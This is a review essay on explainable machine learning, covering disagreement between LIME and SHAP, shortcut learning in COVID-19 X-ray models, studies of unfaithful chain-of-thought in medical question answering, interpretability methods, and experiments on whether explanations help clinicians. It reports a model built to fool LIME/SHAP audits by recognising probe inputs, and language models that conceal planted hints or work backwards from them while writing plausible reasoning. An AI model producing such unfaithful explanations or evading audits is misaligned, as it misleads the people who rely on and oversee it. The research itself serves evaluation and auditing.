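If two methods explain the same output differently, at least one of them might be wrong. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists. Of these, 22 almost always used several explanation methods, and 21 had often seen them disagree. One described a loan refusal for which two explanations disagreed on whether a bankruptcy counted for or against refusal.

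The researchers then measured how much six methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP, disagreed with one another. One of their data sets covered 4,937 defendants and recorded seven facts about each, including age, race and number of prior offences. They trained a neural network to predict whether COMPAS had rated each defendant as high or low risk, so the explanations describe an imitation of COMPAS, not its secret formula. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the two rankings of the seven facts tended to run in opposite directions for some defendants.

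The methods agreed better on which facts made the top five, but with only seven to choose from, two random lists of five would share 71% of their entries on average. With news articles, where every word is an input, most pairs of methods put the same word in the same position less than 10% of the time. With images, LIME and SHAP, which both worked with large patches, agreed closely, with a rank correlation of 0.90, while two methods that worked with single pixels showed virtually no agreement, with a correlation of 0.001.

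Some of this disagreement is harmless, because the methods measure different things. Suppose a risk score is 3 × prior offences + 0.2 × days in jail, and a defendant has one prior offence and 60 days in jail. The gradient ranks prior offences first, because one more offence would add 3 points and one more day only 0.2. Multiplying the gradient by the input ranks days in jail first, because they contributed 12 of the 15 points. Both rankings are correct. The study's results on the defendants fit this pattern. Plain gradients agreed with SmoothGrad, and methods that involve multiplying by the input agreed with each other, but the two groups disagreed strongly.

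Users rarely know which question they are asking. In a further experiment, data scientists and researchers looked at pairs of explanations for the same defendant and said which they would rely on. Krishna and colleagues reported that 86% of the responses either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or admitted to not knowing how to decide. Participants chose SHAP in about two-thirds of the disagreements that involved it. A defence lawyer who wanted to know whether race had raised a client's score could get a different answer depending on which method the analyst favoured.

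Agreement between explanation methods does not prove much either. *Development and validation of a deep learning model* (2024) describes a network for detecting signs of tuberculosis in the X-rays of immigrants and refugees bound for the United States. Its Grad-CAM and XRAI maps generally marked similar regions for both correct detections and false alarms, so their agreement did not show that a detection was correct.

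A supplier can also deliberately manipulate LIME and SHAP explanations, as shown in work by Slack and others that Krishna and colleagues cite. Both methods test the model on artificial cases, which often look different from real ones. A dishonest supplier could build a model that recognises the artificial cases and ignores race when scoring them, but uses race to score real people. A regulator using such explanations to check for discrimination would also need to examine the model's decisions on real cases.

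### The shortcut in COVID-19 X-ray models

Researchers have nevertheless used explanation methods to find serious faults in models. Early in the pandemic, several teams reported that their neural networks could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained networks in the same way to find out what such networks had learned.

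The 112,120 training X-rays without COVID-19 came from a single American hospital, while the 408 with COVID-19 came from scientific publications and websites, so a network could get nearly every answer right by recognising where an image came from. When the researchers tested their networks on X-rays from Spain, predictive performance fell by half.

Saliency maps suggested why, because they sometimes highlighted the lungs but also often highlighted the letters marking the patient's left or right side, arrows, the edges of the image, and the area around the heart and diaphragm. The style of the letters and the positioning of patients differed between the two sources.

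The team then trained another kind of network to redraw an X-ray without COVID-19 as if it had COVID-19, and vice versa. This is close to a counterfactual explanation, since the redrawn image would have received the other result. The network changed the cloudiness of the lungs, which is a real sign of the disease, but it also added and removed letters and altered the borders.

Neither method proved that the detectors used these features, so the researchers tested the features directly. When they swapped the letters between a positive and a negative image, the predicted odds of COVID-19 moved in the expected direction, and by more than when they swapped random patches of the same size. Moving the collarbone area to the top of the image also raised the predicted odds.

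Testing on another hospital's data would not have exposed every problem, because some differences in positioning existed in both data sets. A network that relied on them would keep part of its accuracy at the new hospital for the wrong reason. DeGrave and colleagues concluded that only a minority of the performance came from real signs of disease. The problem has persisted in larger studies. *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays* (2024) found maps that marked heart-monitor wires, breathing tubes and annotations as well as lung disease.

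The method worked here because letters and wires are visible objects in places that should not affect a diagnosis. If a network estimated a patient's sex from the shape of the chest and used it to predict COVID-19, the map might cover the chest and look sensible. The researchers also had thousands of images, so they could form a suspicion and then alter the images to test it. A doctor with one patient and one heat map cannot form or test a suspicion in this way.

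### "False hope" and the reply

*The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* (Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, 2021) is the best-known criticism of these methods in medicine. It argues that, in decisions about individual patients, current methods are unlikely to bring the benefits that supporters of explainable AI expect, namely trust from health workers, transparent decisions and less bias. It also cautions against making explanations compulsory for AI in clinical use.

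Babic and colleagues also argue that post hoc explanations give users "ersatz understanding", in which they believe they understand the model but have only seen a rationalisation of it. They add that changing a few pixels can produce a very different explanation, and that an approximate account can confuse people investigating a mistake. A legal requirement for explanations might also push developers towards models that are easier to approximate but less accurate. They would prefer regulators to ask for clinical trials.

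Hatherley and colleagues defend post hoc explanations while conceding quite a lot:

| Critics' premise | Response |
|---|---|
| Post hoc explanations only approximate the model's workings | Accept |
| An explanation that does not reproduce those workings cannot improve understanding | Reject |
| Explaining an output does not justify it | Accept, but an explanation can help a doctor justify a decision |
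| Explanations can be biased and make people rely on AI too much | Accept, but so can human explanations, and designers can reduce the risk |

The main dispute is whether these explanations help people understand a model. Hatherley and colleagues point out that scientists learn from idealised models that are literally false. They also cite an experiment by Wang and Yin in which explanations helped people predict how a model's output would change when its inputs changed. Someone who can make such predictions has some understanding of the model, even without knowing how it computes its output.

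The lactate example supports both sides. A doctor who sees 17 points for lactate will correctly expect the risk to fall if lactate becomes normal, which is more than she knew before. But she will expect 23% when the interacting model gives 16%, and with an alert at 20% she will wrongly conclude that the alert would still have gone off. The comparison with science is too generous, because a physicist who ignores friction knows what she has left out and roughly how much it matters, while a doctor cannot tell from a SHAP chart how much interaction it hides.

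The remedies that Hatherley and colleagues suggest for misleading explanations include combining several of them. This could help if the methods estimate the same quantity with some random error. It makes less sense when one method gives a slope and another gives a share of the total, because their average has no clear meaning. Hatherley and colleagues also don't directly answer the complaint that tiny changes in the input can alter the explanation, and they say little about investigating mistakes. Part of their case relies on experiments with doctors, which have had mixed results.

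Ahmed, Okesanya and colleagues (2025), in *The ethics of data mining in healthcare*, propose that hospitals continuously log predictions with their LIME or SHAP explanations so that independent auditors can examine them. Such a log would help, but the explanations are the least valuable part of it, because if the hospital keeps the inputs and the exact version of the model, an auditor can compute any explanation later and run tests that nobody thought of at the time.

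Rudin objects that an explanation of a black box must be wrong somewhere. That matters little to a team like DeGrave's, which used the maps only to decide what to test. Babic and colleagues make an exception for this use, since researchers can treat explanations as hypotheses. DeGrave and colleagues go further and want explainable AI to be a prerequisite for clinical use. The positions are compatible if this prerequisite means that developers must search for shortcuts before a model reaches patients, but need not supply a heat map with every patient's result.

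Babic and colleagues also make an exception for rationing. If a hospital used predictions of kidney damage to allocate scarce dialysis machines, they would want a readable model from the outset, even a less accurate one, because the people competing for the machines are entitled to a fair procedure with reasons fixed in advance. The same argument applies to an agency that allocates home care or housing. A SHAP chart would show a refused applicant roughly how much each factor contributed to her score, but she could not use it to work out what correcting her record would have changed. A checked counterfactual would show her that, but not whether the rule was fair.

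## Explanations written by language models, and the study of their internals

A language model can write an explanation of its own answer without LIME, SHAP or any other added method, but the explanation may not reflect how it reached that answer. If a nurse asks why it rated a patient as urgent, it will write a few sensible sentences about blood pressure and breathing, though blood pressure may not have affected the rating. The model produces this explanation as it does all its text, by predicting what comes next, and it could argue just as fluently for the opposite rating.

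Many models also write out a series of steps before they answer, known as a chain of thought. Reasoning models, which developers train to do this at length, write a reasoning trace and then a response. The steps often make the answer more accurate, and readers can easily take them for a record of how the model reached it. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to classify 1,000 papers on chain-of-thought methods. In 217 of them, the method or a safety claim depended on treating the steps as such a record. This was true of 14 of the 35 papers on medical AI, which the team also checked by hand.

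### Plausible and faithful explanations

An explanation can be plausible, meaning it would convince a knowledgeable reader, without being faithful. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi, 2026) gives an example from a medical exam. A newborn girl has a small jaw, a cleft palate and a heart defect, and her mother took lithium early in the pregnancy. GPT-4o-mini diagnosed DiGeorge syndrome, a genetic disorder, and cited the facial features and the heart defect. A paediatrician would find this plausible, since both are typical signs.

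The researchers then deleted one cited concept at a time and asked again. The answer stayed the same when they deleted the mention of the jaw and palate, but changed when they deleted the heart defect. By this test, only the heart defect affected the answer, although the explanation had cited both concepts.

Across six models and 150 questions, deleting a concept that the model had cited in its explanation changed the answer only 23.3% of the time. A doctor who saw two good signs of DiGeorge syndrome in a newborn would also keep the diagnosis if one were missing, so an unchanged answer doesn't prove that the model ignored the deleted sign. Nor does a changed answer show that the model relied on it, because GPT-4o-mini also switched to a different diagnosis when the researchers only reworded the newborn's case. Deletions changed wrong answers more often (39.8%) than right ones (21.2%), possibly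 because the wrong answers were easier to change with any edit.

### Planting a hint

Another test adds something to the question that should not affect the answer:

1. Ask the question and record the answer.
2. Ask it again with a hint that points to a different answer.
3. Keep the cases in which the model switched to the hinted answer.
4. Check whether the written reasoning mentions the hint.

The approach goes back to Turpin and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They showed GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 several example questions in which the correct option was always in the same position. The models then tended to choose that position for new questions, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36%. In their explanations, the models justified the wrong answers without mentioning the pattern.

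In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tested whether reasoning models acknowledge planted answers. According to Barez and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so only about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Such rates depend heavily on the type of hint. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a study of logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

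Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, ran the test on 100 medical exam questions. Their hint stated that a certain option was correct. The table shows the results when the hint was wrong.

| Model | Chose the hinted answer | Fall in accuracy | Explanation mentioned the hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 74% | 65 points | Almost never |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 80% | 69 points | 51% |
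| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85% | 74 points | Almost never |

Developers train these models to follow hints to some extent, since a user who states the answer may know something. The models' failure to mention the hint is more worrying, because a doctor who reads the explanation would see a medical argument and no sign that the answer came from the prompt. The models may acknowledge hints somewhat more often than the results show, because the researchers used software that searched for certain phrases, which could miss other wordings. The researchers also tried Turpin's trick with the position of the answer, and it had almost no effect on these newer models.

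In a separate experiment, Afolabi and colleagues deleted the part of the question that each reasoning step relied on. Only about 10% of these deletions changed the answer. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), a review, calls faithfulness the clearest gap in the field and this experiment the closest existing attempt to fill it. The review also repeats the finding that deletions helped about as often as they hurt. That comparison is misleading because the rate of help is measured among the 8 to 14 questions each model got wrong, and the rate of harm among the many it got right. Overall, the deletions lowered accuracy by 1 to 5 points.

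### Invented evidence and bare assertions

Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026) ran the largest of these medical tests in *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*. They added one misleading sentence to each of 8,627 questions. In one version, the sentence was an invented clinical claim that supported a wrong option. In another, it only asserted that the wrong option was correct. They then checked whether the models' responses mentioned the sentence on 1,153 of the questions.

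| Model | Chose the wrong option: invented claim | Chose the wrong option: bare assertion | Response silent: invented claim | Response silent: bare assertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (14B version) | 63% | 73% | 10% | 73% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 43% | 62% | 54% | 93% |
| GPT-5.4 | 21% | 49% | 52% | 87% |

The bare assertion misled every model more often than the invented evidence did, and the responses mentioned it less often. Some of these omissions are harmless, because the assertion did not affect the answer. But 87% of GPT-5.4's responses to the assertion did not mention it, and 61% of those chose the wrong option. Roughly half of all its responses to the assertion (0.87 × 0.61) were therefore wrong and did not mention it.

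The reasoning traces mentioned the misleading sentence in 81% to 98% of cases, far more often than the responses did. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) found a similar gap in 10,506 cases where a hint had influenced the answer. In 55.4% of them the trace referred to the hint but the answer did not, and in 11.8% neither did.

Linzmayer and Elhadad had a second language model look for answers that the planted sentence had corrupted. It caught 78% of them when it read an open model's trace and had guidance on what to look for, with false alarms in 5% of sound cases. It never caught more than 32% from the responses alone. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google withhold the full traces of their leading models, so a hospital that uses one usually has only the less informative text.

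### Does silence make the reasoning unfaithful?

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. For example, a hint might lead a model to give more weight to one symptom, and its written reasoning about that symptom might then actually produce the answer.

Linzmayer and Elhadad have some evidence that the written steps carried the planted sentence's influence and affected the answer. They took 40 traces in which the small DeepSeek model had reached the planted answer without mentioning the planted sentence. They cut each trace off at various points, attached the first part to the original question without the planted sentence, and let the model finish. When the planted sentence had contained invented evidence, the model gave the wrong answer at least half the time once it had received about a third of the trace. When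 the sentence had only asserted the answer, this took about 72% of the trace.

The objection shows that a trace can describe real reasoning even if it doesn't mention the hint, but a reader still can't tell from such a trace whether something irrelevant influenced the decision. Barez and colleagues also require a faithful explanation to be complete, meaning that it includes every critical cause. By that standard, a trace that omits the hint is unfaithful even if every step in it contributed to the decision.

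*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) also found unfaithful reasoning in response to ordinary questions without planted hints, though less in reasoning models than in others.

### Changing the patient instead

An auditor can change a fact about the patient in the same way. *Gender-Dependent Diagnostic Substitution in LLM Medical Triage* (2026) gave models identical neurological symptoms for men and women. For young women, the models tended to diagnose idiopathic intracranial hypertension, a build-up of pressure around the brain with no known cause, and rated the case as less urgent. For men, they tended to give a general diagnosis of raised pressure and a referral to the emergency room.

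The symptoms required urgent examination whatever the cause, but a doctor reading one of these explanations would probably accept it, because the condition is more common in young women. Someone would have to submit the same case twice to see the difference.

Asking a model to reason can also change its decision. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026) found that step-by-step prompting made emergency triage less accurate and made the models more likely to change their decisions when the patient's gender changed. *From Promising Capability to Pervasive Bias* (2025), by contrast, found little or no demographic bias in reasoning models. A hospital therefore has to test the version it will use, because adding written reasons may change the decisions.

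These studies are all medical, but a benefits agency could run the same test without access to the model's parameters, by changing only the claimant's nationality in a set of files.

### Looking inside the network

Other researchers try to find out what happens in the network itself. For each token, which is a word or part of a word, every layer of a language model produces a long list of numbers. Much of this work in recent years has used a second, smaller network called a sparse autoencoder to translate the list into features that people might recognise:

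f = σ(Wx + b)

x̂ = Vf + c

Here x is the original list, f is a longer list of features, and x̂ is an attempt to rebuild x from those features. The function σ sets most features to zero. Training adjusts W, V, b and c so that x̂ is as close to x as possible. Because only a few features can be active at once, each one ideally stands for a single concept.

Bouzid, Bannur and colleagues (2025), in *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders*, applied sparse autoencoders to MAIRA-2, a Microsoft model that drafts chest X-ray reports. They converted 4,096 numbers per token into 16,384 features, about 256 of which were active at a time. GPT-4o then wrote a label for each feature, and the researchers tested whether the label predicted when the feature would be active.

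Some labels worked well, including one about placing or removing chest tubes. But only 288 features, or 1.8%, scored above 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1, and 46% scored below 0.5, the score expected from guessing. The labelling may explain part of the failure, since GPT-4o saw only text and not the X-rays. When the researchers turned individual features up or down, the reports sometimes changed as intended, but sometimes other content changed or nothing did.

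Feature labels derived from general text can be badly wrong for clinical notes. Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, found a feature labelled "references to vehicle maintenance and repairs" that responded to heart valve replacements in clinical notes.

They also found a feature in two small Gemma models that responded to the words "African American", and also to cocaine, gunshot wounds and prison. They asked the models whether 500 hospital patients were at risk of becoming belligerent, with and without this feature turned up. Turning it up raised the share of "yes" answers by 51 percentage points in one model and 80 in the other. Turning up a feature for white patients had little effect. None of the models' written reasoning gave race as a factor, and one example cited stress and medication instead.

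The feature also responds to violence and prison, so turning it up may have suggested those directly. Ahsan and Wallace's description of this as changing only the patient's race is therefore too strong, but the result still shows an association that the models' explanations did not reveal. Removing the association was harder. Switching the feature off reduced the share of Black patients in invented cases of cocaine abuse from 88% to 46%, but this worked much less well on realistic notes.

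### Tracing a computation

Circuit tracing maps how features influence one another on the way to an answer. Barez and colleagues describe how Lindsey and others at Anthropic traced Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. The model combined a rough estimate, "something near 36" plus "something near 60", with other features that calculated the sum. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, it described the school method of adding the digits and carrying the one. People make similar mistakes, like the shoppers who chose the stockings on the far right and explained their choice by quality.

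In another case, the researchers gave the model a trigonometry problem and a hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote a derivation that ended in 4, but the trace showed that it had worked backwards from the hint and invented an intermediate value of 0.8 to fit. Someone reading only the derivation might have spotted the bad arithmetic, but could not have seen that it came from the hint.

These methods also need checking. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn that many interpretability methods, including sparse autoencoders, can produce plausible explanations of networks with random parameters. Researchers found the same weakness in some saliency maps by scrambling the network. The paper's title refers to a study in which a brain scanner and the standard analysis of the time seemed to show a dead fish responding to human emotions.

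### Are single neurons readable after all?

Researchers adopted sparse autoencoders because neurons, the individual units of a network, seemed impossible to interpret. One well-known neuron in an image network responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons uses the same neurons for unrelated concepts. Anthropic (2023) concluded that the individual neuron was not "a natural unit for human understanding".

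*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, a late 2026 essay by Cammarata for the interpretability company Goodfire, disputes that view. Cammarata argues that researchers misread the early evidence and that many messy neurons resulted from design faults that newer networks have largely fixed. Counting each neuron's positive and negative outputs separately, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job and about 7% have two related jobs. Cammarata calls the argument a working hypothesis and notes that the percentages depend on what counts as one job.

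Two technical studies followed in November. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, wrote short descriptions of neurons in a related model and gave them to a second model, which predicted with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would respond to a passage. However, the passages used for comparison were random text, which is easier to rule out than text on a similar subject. At Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, studied what neurons add to the output. One neuron helped to produce the name "John" both in answers about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and in answers about who wrote the fourth Gospel, so its effect on the output was the same even though the subjects were unrelated. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of sampled cases or fewer.

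Earlier in the year, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, had also found that neurons could replace autoencoder features in circuit tracing. If these results hold up, researchers can study the language model directly and avoid the errors that an autoencoder introduces.

Even if people could interpret individual neurons, they would have a very large number to read. Tigges and colleagues could switch off about 92% of the neuron activity they tested with little loss of performance. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply to their work, points out that this still left 320 neurons per layer for each token. In a model with 40 such layers, that would be 12,800 neurons for every token of a patient's notes. The reply also tested 23 models and found that larger ones needed more neurons, though a smaller share of their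 total. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about 20 times as many as the smallest.

None of this work yet gives a patient or a court a usable reason. A list of thousands of neurons would be of little use to a lawyer, and a shorter list would depend on someone's choice of what to leave out. The labels usually come from another language model, so the other side could challenge them. Normally, only the provider of a commercial model can do the analysis. Even a perfect trace would explain what caused a refusal without justifying it.

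The methods are more useful for deciding what to test. If a regulator with access to a triage model found a feature that linked race with violence, it could change the race stated in real notes and check whether the model's ratings changed. Any change would be evidence that a court could understand, regardless of how the judge interpreted the feature.

### Checking the source

A language model can also cite documents that support its answer. In retrieval-augmented generation, software searches a collection, such as clinical guidelines or benefits regulations, and passes the results to the model to cite. A pharmacist who reads "reduce the dose if kidney function is below this level" can then check the cited guideline. The pharmacist doesn't need to know how the model works, and the check is useful even if the model reached its answer before finding the citation.

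The check is necessary because the citations are often poor. *An automated framework for assessing how well LLMs cite relevant medical references* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on 800 medical questions. Between 50% and 90% of the responses were not fully supported by the sources they cited. GPT-4o with web search did best, but about 30% of its statements were unsupported, and nearly half its responses were not fully supported.

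*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) found similar problems in legal research products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters that retrieve real legal documents. Between 17% and 33% of the products' answers contained a false statement or relied on a source that did not support the claim. Both studies tested models from 2024 or earlier, so current ones may well do better, but an agency would need to measure this on its own questions.

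Some products now use AI to check AI output. Moore's *The Trust and Transparency Problem in Commercial Agentic AI for Healthcare* describes Anthropic's Claude Science, in which one AI agent reviews the citations, calculations and figures that others produce. Moore distinguishes auditing what such a system produced from understanding how it works, and warns that the provider can change how it works without the user having any control over this. Auditing the output may be enough for a single recommendation.

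A correct citation can still support a bad decision. The cited guideline may be out of date, or the answer may leave out an exception in the next paragraph, such as one for pregnant patients. The retrieved document may also be wrong. Linzmayer and Elhadad note that doctors sometimes copy a mistaken diagnosis from one progress note to the next until it looks like established history. A model that cites the latest note would quote it accurately but repeat the mistaken diagnosis.

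Most decisions about people depend on facts as well as rules. If an agency refuses a claim because the claimant's income is over the limit, a link to the regulation lets her check the limit but not the income. She also needs to know which bank statement the figure came from and which deposits the software counted. With the regulation and the bank statement, she could show that the software had counted a loan as income, without anyone having to explain how the language model works.

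## Whether explanations improve human decisions

People who argue for readable models, heat maps or written reasons often predict that someone who can see why a model gave its output will follow it when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. Regulators have relied on this prediction too. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the US Food and Drug Administration has asked developers to make a model's logic as transparent as possible so that clinicians can review it. Researchers can test the prediction by giving people right and wrong outputs, with and without explanations, and comparing their decisions.

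### Measuring reliance

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other information suggests it is wrong. For example, a radiologist may notice a likely fracture but report the X-ray as normal because the software found nothing. Doctors can also make the opposite mistake and ignore good advice. In an experiment with 372 Danish GPs on urinary tract infections, an AI diagnosis persuaded the doctors less than an equivalent rapid test did, according to DIW Berlin's *KI-Diagnose überzeugt Hausärzt\*innen weniger als ein gleichwertiger Schnelltest* (2026).

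Appropriate reliance means following an AI's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. To measure it, an experimenter can ask for a person's answer before and after the advice, then look at the cases where the person's first answer differed from the AI's. Suppose a caseworker checks 100 benefit claims and at first disagrees with the AI about 30, and the AI is right about 20 of those. Appropriate reliance would mean switching to the AI's answer in those 20 cases and rejecting it in the other 10.

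| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Switches to the AI's answer when the AI is right | 10 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Switches to the AI's answer when the AI is wrong | 5 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Correct final decisions among the 30 | 15 | 18 |

The explanations have made her more accurate because she now follows the AI 80% of the time instead of 50%, but she is no better at telling when it is wrong. If the AI had been right in only 10 of the 30 cases, the same change would have reduced her correct decisions from 15 to 12.

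An experiment therefore has to include wrong outputs. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* used only cases where the advice was correct, so a participant who always agreed would have scored perfectly.

When the answer is a number, researchers often calculate the weight of advice:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's estimate − first estimate|

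Someone who values a flat at $800,000, sees the model's estimate of $1 million and settles on $900,000 has a weight of advice of 0.5. The measure shows how far people moved towards the model's estimate, but not whether they were right to move.

### A flat with three bathrooms

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested readable models in four online experiments with 3,800 members of the public. Participants estimated the prices of New York flats with help from a linear regression. They all saw the same flats and predictions, but the model used either two or eight facts about each flat, and its weights were either visible or hidden.

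People who saw the weights of the two-fact model were the best at guessing what it would predict. But they did not follow it more closely than people who saw the eight-fact model as a black box. Following it would have helped them on ordinary flats, where the model was more accurate than the participants.

The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so its price for a one-bedroom flat with three bathrooms was far too high. People who could see the model's weights, including this one, corrected the mistake less than people who could not. The same thing happened in a second experiment with prices closer to the US average.

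The researchers suspected that the extra numbers had distracted people from the flat itself, and two further experiments support this. When participants gave their own estimates before seeing the model, those who then saw its weights corrected its mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. When a message pointed out that a flat was unusual, the disadvantage of seeing the weights almost disappeared.

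The participants were not experts, and the experiments included only two unusual flats. The result is also weak evidence about Caruana's pneumonia model, because that team could study the asthma graph at length before any hospital used the model. Readable weights may be very useful to a developer looking for faults but distract a nurse who has a minute to decide about one patient.

### Clinicians and deliberately biased models

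The best-known medical experiment tested heat maps. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The clinicians reviewed descriptions and chest X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease.

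Each clinician first assessed two patients without AI and then six with it. The AI was a reasonably accurate model for three of the six and a model the researchers had deliberately biased for the other three. One biased model gave every patient aged 80 or over a high probability of pneumonia. About half the clinicians also saw heat maps of the areas that most influenced the AI.

| What the clinicians saw | Change from their accuracy without AI (73.0%) | 95% confidence interval |
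|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +0.5 to +5.2 |
| Standard model with heat maps | +4.4 points | +2.0 to +6.9 |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased model with heat maps | −9.1 points | −13.2 to −4.9 |

With the biased models, clinicians who saw heat maps did 2.3 points better than those who did not, but the confidence interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2. The maps may have helped somewhat, but even a gain of 7.2 points would not have made up for the 11.3 points that clinicians lost with the biased models.

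In one patient without pneumonia, the model's map highlighted the bones instead of the lungs, because bone density is a sign of age. Some clinicians diagnosed pneumonia anyway. To catch the mistake, they would have had to notice the marks on the bones, realise that the model was estimating the patient's age, and conclude that its answer was worthless. Jabbour told the University of Michigan that a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it communicates.

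The clinicians worked from written cases, so they could not examine the patient or ask a colleague. The biases were also extreme. Most models in hospitals probably have subtler faults, which should be even harder to spot on a heat map.

Heat maps may add little even when the model is good. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a saliency heat map. The last increase was not statistically significant. The study was one of only eight in the review (15.7%) judged to have a low risk of bias.

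### Explanations from language models

Language models generate explanations of their own outputs in fluent prose, which is easier to read than a heat map and may be more persuasive. Xu and colleagues (2026) tested nearly 800 people, from members of the public to primary care doctors, with an AI that diagnosed skin conditions. Some participants saw only the AI's prediction and confidence, while others also saw similar images, a heat map or a language model's explanation.

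Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that the language model's explanations raised the public's accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and lowered it by about 21% when the AI was wrong. If both figures measure the change in the same way, the AI would have to be right about 62% of the time for the gains to balance the losses. The public did become more accurate overall, which Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers and the lead author of the "false hope" paper, attributes to the quality of the AI rather than to users' better judgement.

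The doctors' accuracy held steady when the AI was wrong. According to Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, they did best with the prediction alone, and language model explanations helped them least. The doctors had a different task from the public, who only had to say whether a mole was cancerous rather than list possible diagnoses. But medical students, who did the doctors' task, deferred to wrong advice more than the doctors did, which suggests that experience matters.

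Even the doctors deferred to the AI more when they saw its answer before forming their own. This fits the experiment with New York flats, in which people corrected the model better after making their own estimates.

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports a much more favourable result. The researchers randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to work through 20 cases each, either alone or with one of three kinds of GPT-4 output.

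| GPT-4's output | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over working alone |
|---|---|---|
| A diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points |
| Five possible diagnoses with short reasons | 65% (first choice) | 2.5 points |
| A diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points |

Only the gain from step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant. Radiologists who saw this reasoning also did 7.2 points better than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation. The paper concludes that explanations help doctors find and correct the model's errors.

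The table suggests another reason, because the radiologists gained most from the output that was most often right. GPT-4 diagnosed 16 of the 20 cases correctly with step-by-step reasoning, compared with 15 when it gave little explanation. A radiologist who followed the extra correct answer could score five points higher, which might account for much of the 7.2. According to the paper, the difference in GPT-4's accuracy was not statistically significant. But the radiologists saw these particular answers, and a correct one could help them even if GPT-4 had got it right by luck. To isolate the effect of the explanation, an experiment would have to show every group the same diagnoses.

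### Officials who had only a score

Experiments of this kind are much rarer in public agencies. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied a child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff use a risk score to help decide which reports to investigate. A technical fault had produced some wrong scores, and staff were less likely to follow the tool's recommendation in those cases, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it.

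The staff managed this without an explanation of the score, probably because they had other information, such as what the caller had said. Because the study examined real decisions, it is better evidence about daily work than an online experiment. But the staff did not catch every wrong score, and the study cannot show whether explanations would have helped them catch more.

In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) ran three experiments in the Netherlands, the last with 1,345 civil servants. Participants were no more likely to follow a prediction from an algorithm than one from a human expert. In the second experiment, members of the public were more likely to follow advice that matched a stereotype, whatever its source. The civil servants did not show this pattern, perhaps because they took part soon after a scandal over a discriminatory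 algorithm in Dutch childcare benefits. The experiments did not test explanations. An agency that wants to know whether a list of risk factors would help its fraud investigators currently has to rely mostly on evidence from medicine or run its own test.

### When people can check what they see

An explanation is likely to help if it makes a mistake easier to find. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (2024), Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues gave heat maps to factory workers looking for defects in electronic products and to radiologists looking for lung lesions. Performance was 7.7 percentage points higher in the factory and 4.7 points higher among the radiologists than with the same kind of AI without heat maps. Bearth and colleagues cite this work as evidence that transparency helps experts follow accurate recommendations and reject inaccurate ones.

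The task may explain why this result differs from Jabbour's. If a map marks one corner of a circuit board, a worker can check that corner for a defect. A map that highlights the lungs of a patient with respiratory failure is harder for a doctor to check, because several of the possible diseases affect the lungs.

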